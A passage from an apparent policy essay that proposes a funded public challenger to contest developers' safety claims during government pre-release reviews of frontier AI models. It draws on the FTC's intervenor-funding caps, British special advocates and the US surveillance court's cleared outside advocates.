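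Repeat funding can help, because a group that has taken part in several cases should know what to look for. But a regular recipient may avoid offending the agency that pays it, and newcomers may have little chance of funding. In 1980 Congress limited each FTC participant to $75,000 per proceeding and $50,000 per year. A cap that low would be too low for testing frontier models. At the cost of UK AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, $50,000 would pay for about 300 runs, with nothing left for staff.

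### A challenger for a 30-day review

A full nuclear hearing would not fit into the 30-day review proposed in the American AI Security Act, since Kendall's cross-examination alone took almost two weeks. An AI authority could not begin the review by inviting groups to apply for funding either, because the review might end before it had chosen one. Paying groups only after the decision would exclude any that could not afford computing power and specialists in advance.

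A permanent public challenger would avoid these problems. It would be an office with its own testers, separate from the authority's reviewers. It would receive the submission and access to the model on the first day. By day 10 it would have to name the claims it disputed, up to a limit of three, such as the claim that a safeguard blocks a certain kind of attack. The developer would hand over the relevant logs, and the challenger would run its own tests. Around day 22, a two-day hearing would let each side question the other's testers and the authority's reviewers. The authority would then have about a week to decide.

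If the challenger found nothing worth disputing, it should say so and let the review continue without a hearing. That would save time and make the objections it did raise more credible. Someone other than the head of the authority should appoint the challenger's director for a fixed term, so that the authority could not punish a director who embarrassed it.

Twenty staff at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, a tenth as much as the 200 reviewers discussed earlier. The same levy on developers could pay for both. If developers submitted 20 models a year, the office would have an average of one person-year for each model, so it would have to concentrate on the most dangerous ones.

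Much of the evidence would be secret. For trade secrets, the authority could issue a protective order, which lets a party's lawyers and experts read confidential material but forbids them to disclose it or use it outside the case. Outside experts could then help the challenger if they did not work for a competing developer. Lawyers and experts would also need security clearances to see classified tests.

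British courts have used special advocates to handle secret evidence since 1997. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue on behalf of a person who may not see it, often someone facing deportation. After seeing the evidence, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the case against them to give their advocates useful instructions. Under a 2015 law, the US court that approves secret surveillance can also appoint outsiders with security clearance to argue before it.

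A special advocate in an AI review could collect questions from independent researchers before reading the classified results. The authority could help by publishing a short outline of the claims in dispute. But a lawyer working alone would be unlikely to notice a fault in a benchmark, such as the wrong router setting in UK AISI's Zero Energy test, so the advocate would need testers with security clearance who could rerun part of the work. If Congress would not pay for a permanent challenger, the next best choice would be a small panel of advocates and testers on call for each review.

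The challenger would also need party status so that it could appeal. An appeal months after release would do little good if the model had already caused harm or thieves had taken its weights. The law could let the challenger ask a judge to delay a release for a few days while the judge considered whether the authority had ignored serious evidence. The judge should require more than a disagreement between experts, because otherwise the challenger could delay every model.

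Accounts of the American AI Security Act, the FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act mention neither funded intervenors nor special advocates. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois create no approval proceeding in which anyone could intervene. The EU AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the law, but it does not fund their tests or give them a right to question the provider's witnesses.
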